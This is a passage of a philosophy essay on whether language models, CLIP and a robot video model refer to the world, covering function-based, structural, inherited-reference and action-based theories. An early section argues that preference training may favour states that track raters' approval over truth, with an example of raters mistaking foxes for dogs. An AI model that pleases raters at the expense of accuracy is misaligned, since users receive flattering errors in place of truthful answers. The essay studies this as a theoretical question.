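The argument for the second condition relies mainly on the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer true answers, training preserves internal states that help the model give them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Such a state can fail at its function, so error is possible and the model can meet the condition without always being right.

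The weak point is that training rewards approval, which only partly depends on truth. Shea gives the example of a child who learns to clap because a parent smiles, and concludes that the function of the clapping is to make the parent smile. By the same reasoning, the model's function may be to please the people who rate its answers. Suppose these raters mistake 20% of the foxes in a park for dogs. A state that tracked the animals would earn approval for 80% of the foxes, while a state that tracked the raters' opinions would earn it for all of them. Where a model can learn the difference, training favours the state that tracks the raters' opinions.

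The argument is stronger when raters check answers carefully. It is stronger still when the feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a computer runs a program the model wrote and reports whether it works. The conclusion therefore depends on where the feedback came from, which comparing embeddings would not reveal.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that prediction training may sometimes be enough to make a model's states about the world. People can describe any situation in many ways, so it is more efficient for a model to keep track of the situation than to memorise the descriptions. If there are 100 situations and 1,000 ways of phrasing each, a model could memorise 100,000 descriptions, or it could learn the 100 situations and the 1,000 ways of phrasing separately.

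Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its states encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they altered the state for one square, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. So the network used this information, but it doesn't follow that its states were about a board. The moves so far determine the position, so what the states encoded could also be described as a complicated feature of the transcript. A program could generate such transcripts without anyone playing the game. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case because of their strict rules, and they expect prediction alone to provide reference only in limited domains.

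They also dismiss the traditional worries about determinacy as misguided, because they think theories of content should serve scientific explanation. Landau and Keren, by contrast, think any serious theory has to solve the disjunction problem. Some indeterminacy seems harmless. If a frog's state is indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", it is still about something outside the frog. But if a model's state is indeterminate between a dog and a string of tokens, we still don't know whether it is about the world.

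If the two conditions are right, adding pictures or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A text-only model can refer if it has the right history, and a model that receives pixels may still represent only patterns of pixels. Sending instructions to a robot also doesn't help a language model refer if the robot's movements never affect the model's training.

In a later summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful about "vision language action" models such as Google's Gemini Robotics. These models learn from pictures, language, body positions and movements together, so some of their states may survive training because they help produce results in the world. But this largely depends on what the training rewards. If a model learns to reach for a cup only by copying recorded movements, it is rewarded for matching the recording, whether or not its own movement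 would have reached the cup.

### Structure that the system uses

According to structural theories, states can represent things by being arranged the way those things are, like the points on a map. Agreement between models seems most useful under these theories, because two arrangements that match each other might also match the real similarities between things.

The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view of what we can learn about the world from science. A structure is very easy to find if we are free to choose the relation. For example, we could assign one of four mugs to each row of the PMI table for the dog, ball, fox and hen, and define how "related" two mugs are by the table's value for that pair. The mugs would then match the embeddings perfectly, and so would any other four objects. Unless we limit which relations count, a match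 shows only that the world contains enough things.

For Shea, a relation between a system's states represents something only if the system's processing is sensitive to it and the corresponding relation in the world matters to the system's tasks. In a rat's brain, certain cells respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. The rat uses these links to plan short routes to food, and for that task it matters which places are near each other. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could define a relation between the calls that matches how high off the ground each predator is usually found, but the monkeys don't use that relation, so it represents nothing.

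This reply raises a doubt about what similarity scores measure, because researchers compare the captions and the language model never does. The layout of the embeddings matters to content only if it affects the model's processing, for example by causing later layers to treat nearby embeddings alike.

CLIP chooses captions and the robot planner chooses actions by comparing embeddings, so both use such relations and meet Shea's first requirement more plainly than a text-only model does. The second requirement again raises the question of function. The planner's distances matter for moving cups only because engineers gave it that task, and CLIP's similarities matter for matching captions.

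Interventions like those on Chameleon and Othello-GPT can test whether a model uses a relation. For instance, researchers could move a model's state for a fox towards its state for a dog and check whether its answers about the animal's diet, sounds and behaviour all shifted to match. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) warns against inferring content too quickly from a matching structure, but argues that text-only models might represent the world in this way and that whether they do is an empirical question.

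### Words that inherit their reference

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch gives a different account of how a language model's words could refer to things in the world. It draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which someone names a person, others pick up the name, and it keeps referring to that person even when its users know almost nothing about them. Koch argues that a language model inherits reference from its training text in a similar way, because training preserves the link between the words and what they stand for. The argument covers names and a wider class that Koch calls paradigm terms, which are roughly words such as "water" whose reference depends on sample cases.

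A well-known thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller supports the opposite view. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on land. It has never encountered a coconut, so they conclude that it could not learn what "coconut" means. Koch replies that this is a poor test of reference, which requires much less of a speaker but does require a connection with the language. For example, Koch would not count "Kripke was a philosopher" as an English sentence if a random letter generator happened to print it.

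The central question, which Mandelkern and Linzen left open, is whether users of a name must intend to use it as others do. Koch assumes that language models lack mental states like ours but argues that they can still meet the requirements for reference. Anyone who thinks reference requires an intention that language models can't form should reject that conclusion. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly examines whether reference requires human involvement with the world or whether that is only one way to achieve it.

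Koch's argument doesn't rely on agreement with a vision model. If it is right, a language model's word "dog" refers to dogs even if the model's embeddings match no other model's. It also implies that, in the park where caption writers call the fox a dog, their caption is false when the model repeats it, because English speakers in general settle what "dog" refers to.

But Koch's conclusion concerns the words a model produces, and a word can refer to dogs even if the state that led to it is about tokens. The argument also has little bearing on the other two systems. CLIP chooses among captions that people wrote, and the words in those captions already refer. The video model produces no words.

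### Acting on the world

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argue that a system must act on the world to develop genuine understanding, and that language models and similar systems, which learn passively from data, lack this interaction. They work within active inference, a form of predictive processing in which an organism acts on the world as well as predicting it. An animal has to control its surroundings to stay alive, so its internal model must capture what its actions will do, and each action tests that model.

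Action provides a kind of evidence that watching cannot. A passive learner might notice that open umbrellas and wet lawns go together. Opening an umbrella on a dry day would show that umbrellas don't make lawns wet. Two passive models could agree perfectly about umbrellas and lawns without either having run that test.

The contrast is less sharp for language models, because text is full of reports of what happened when people tried things. A language model can learn from those reports, although it didn't choose the experiments and can't repeat one that seems doubtful. The robot's video model goes further, since it predicts the results of particular movements. But it learned from recordings of movements that someone else chose, and it doesn't revise its predictions when the arm misses.

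To change this verdict, a system would at least have to choose its own actions and learn from their results. It might also need to interact with the world in ways that sustain its life, which Pezzulo and colleagues emphasise. If so, even a robot that learned from every failure would not qualify.

Coelho Mollo and Millière may disagree with Pezzulo and colleagues less than they seem to. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some internal states refer to things in the world. They say explicitly that this doesn't amount to understanding, which is the main concern of Pezzulo and colleagues. A cell in the visual system, for example, can represent an edge without understanding edges.

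### Learning new triggers within a prompt

Dretske argued that if an animal can always learn new signals that set off a state, the state's constant content can't be the list of those signals. But developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. From then on, the weights determine which inputs will produce a given state. The list of those inputs may be extremely long, but nothing can be added to it, so it could be what the state is about.

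A language model can still learn from its prompt, the text it receives. Suppose a user explains that the people in a story call dogs "zarns", and the model then answers that a zarn probably barks. It seems that the new word now activates the dog state, although no weight has changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research suggesting that a network can carry out something like a training procedure while it processes a prompt. They also describe an experiment in which a model learned from examples in its prompt to turn colour words into numerical colour codes.

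One could object that the real trigger is the whole prompt, including the explanation, and that the weights already determined how the model would respond to it. But the brain of Dretske's rat at birth, together with the laws of nature, may also determine how the rat will respond after any given series of sights and smells. If this doesn't count against the rat, it shouldn't count against the model. What the model learns disappears with the prompt, but Dretske's argument doesn't obviously require the learning to last.

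Dretske also required the state to have the right function, and the example of the zarns doesn't meet that requirement. The model's behaviour changed because of the user's explanation, not because of the results of its own earlier behaviour. Shea makes a similar distinction between learning from feedback and copying others. A model that writes a program, reads the error message and tries again comes closer to meeting the requirement, because the failure of its first attempt helps to explain its second. So learning within a prompt can plausibly add triggers, and with feedback it might also create a short-lived function.

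CLIP has no such opportunity because it encodes each picture or caption by itself. The robot's predictor receives earlier frames and actions, but it would have to use them to pick up a new sign of an object, and predicting the next frame doesn't require that.

### The three systems compared

The table shows what each approach implies for the systems as they are usually trained.

| Approach | Text-only model | Image-text model (CLIP) | Video model with robot actions |
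|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | Can't favour dogs over tokens | Can't favour dogs over pixels or tokens | Can't favour cups over pixels |
| Functions from feedback | About text after prediction training; perhaps about the world after feedback on true answers | About what captions mention | About cups only by design |
| Structure in use | Possible if later layers use the layout | Uses similarity to match captions | Uses distance to choose actions |
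| Inherited reference | Its words refer | Its captions refer because people wrote them | Has no words |
| Acting on the world | No | No | Predicts results of actions but does not learn from its own |
| Recruiting new triggers | Perhaps, within a prompt | No | Not shown |

According to the function-based approaches, a model's states have content partly because of the model's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an untrained network whose random settings happen to match those of a trained language model. It would give the same answers as the trained model and have the same similarity scores with every vision model. Yet they hold that none of its states would refer to anything, because no learning had selected them. Shea says much the same about an animal that came into existence by chance, but adds that its states would begin to acquire content once it had interacted with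 its surroundings for a while.

Such a coincidence is so unlikely that a high similarity score is still good evidence that a network has been trained, but it is much weaker evidence about what kind of training it had. Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a model that is trained only to predict text but happens to end up with the same parameters as one that was also trained with human feedback to give true answers. The two models would have identical similarity scores, but only the second would have any content that depends on that feedback.
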